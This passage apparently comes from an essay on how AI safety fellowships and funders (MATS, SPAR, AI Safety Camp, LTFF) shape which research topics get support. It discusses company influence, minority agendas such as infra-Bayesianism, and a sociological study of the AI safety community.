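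Critics in the comments on that post focused on the leading AI companies. The policy commenter suspected that people wanted jobs at the companies because of the research there, and also chose that research because they wanted the jobs. Another commenter said that funding had been heavily favoring the kind of research that companies can do, and took little comfort in mentors vouching for their fellows' motives, since many of the mentors had themselves chosen to work at a company.

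MATS replied that more and more people in the field believed the most useful alignment research would happen at the companies, or at outside auditors with special access to their models. Nanda added that some of it could only be done there. They may be right about where the best research will happen, but that doesn't settle which subjects a fellowship should support. If companies can already attract good people to the subjects they prefer, a fellowship may add more by giving a place to someone studying a neglected subject.

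Nobody in the exchange had figures on how much donors or companies had changed the mix of research. MATS could provide some by publishing how much advisers' ratings varied for each mentor it rejected. If many had one very high rating and several low ones, the process is probably screening out unusual ideas, but if most had uniformly low ratings, the advisers simply weren't impressed.

### Do minority agendas survive?

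Defenders of the current system can point out that mentors know more than newcomers about which questions are worth asking. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), respondents were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, tests of models' outward behavior, and governance. All three were well represented in the MATS and SPAR programs that followed. This could mean that the programs reflect expert opinion, though many of the experts also mentor in, advise or fund them.

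Smaller programs and grants also give unusual ideas another chance at support. AI Safety Camp accepts unknown research leads, and one of its teams investigated whether advanced AI is inherently unsafe, a question that a company would have little reason to pursue. The LTFF supported Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should act when it can't assign a definite probability to everything that might happen. Kosoy later mentored MATS fellows. In 2026, a SPAR team set out to build a learning agent based on the theory and test it in situations where the outcome depends on a prediction of the agent's choice.

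Kosoy's theory shows how an idea with few supporters can survive. Kosoy got time to work on it through a grant, students through a fellowship, and a way for other people to try it through a part-time program. But this is one example, and ideas that disappeared for lack of money are much harder to find. The LTFF has closed and its successor puts more emphasis on new organizations, so such a grant may now be harder to get.

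### A sociological study of the community

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who run, fund or take part in the programs. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang studied the field from outside in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They treated AI safety as an "epistemic community", a network of people who share beliefs about what is true and important and who influence policy through their expertise.

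Ahmed and colleagues examine four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Forums and career advisers draw in newcomers and teach them which risks matter most. The newcomers then research those risks, which makes the field look more established to the next group. In this account, ideas from effective altruism and the study of existential risk shape the research from the beginning, and members carry those ideas into companies, universities and government.

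Some evidence from the fellowships fits this account well. MATS scored its Summer 2026 applicants on how closely their ranking of AI risks matched a reference ordering, so it was selecting partly for agreement. The same people also have several roles. Habryka recommended grants for the LTFF, launched Lightcone Commons, leads the organization that runs LessWrong, and is offering a MATS stream for Winter 2027.

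Other evidence fits less well. MATS cut back its most popular subject on purpose, and SPAR offers projects on EU regulation and on how AI affects students' choice of degree, which don't require any particular view of existential risk. The study came out before most of this expansion, so it may describe the field of 2023 better than today's.

It is also an interpretation of how a community works, not a measurement of its research, so it doesn't estimate how many projects would have had a different subject if other people had chosen the mentors or provided the money. Shared beliefs are common in scientific fields and don't make the research wrong, but they make it more likely that everyone will overlook the same problem. That is a good reason to include some mentors and advisers who disagree with the rest.
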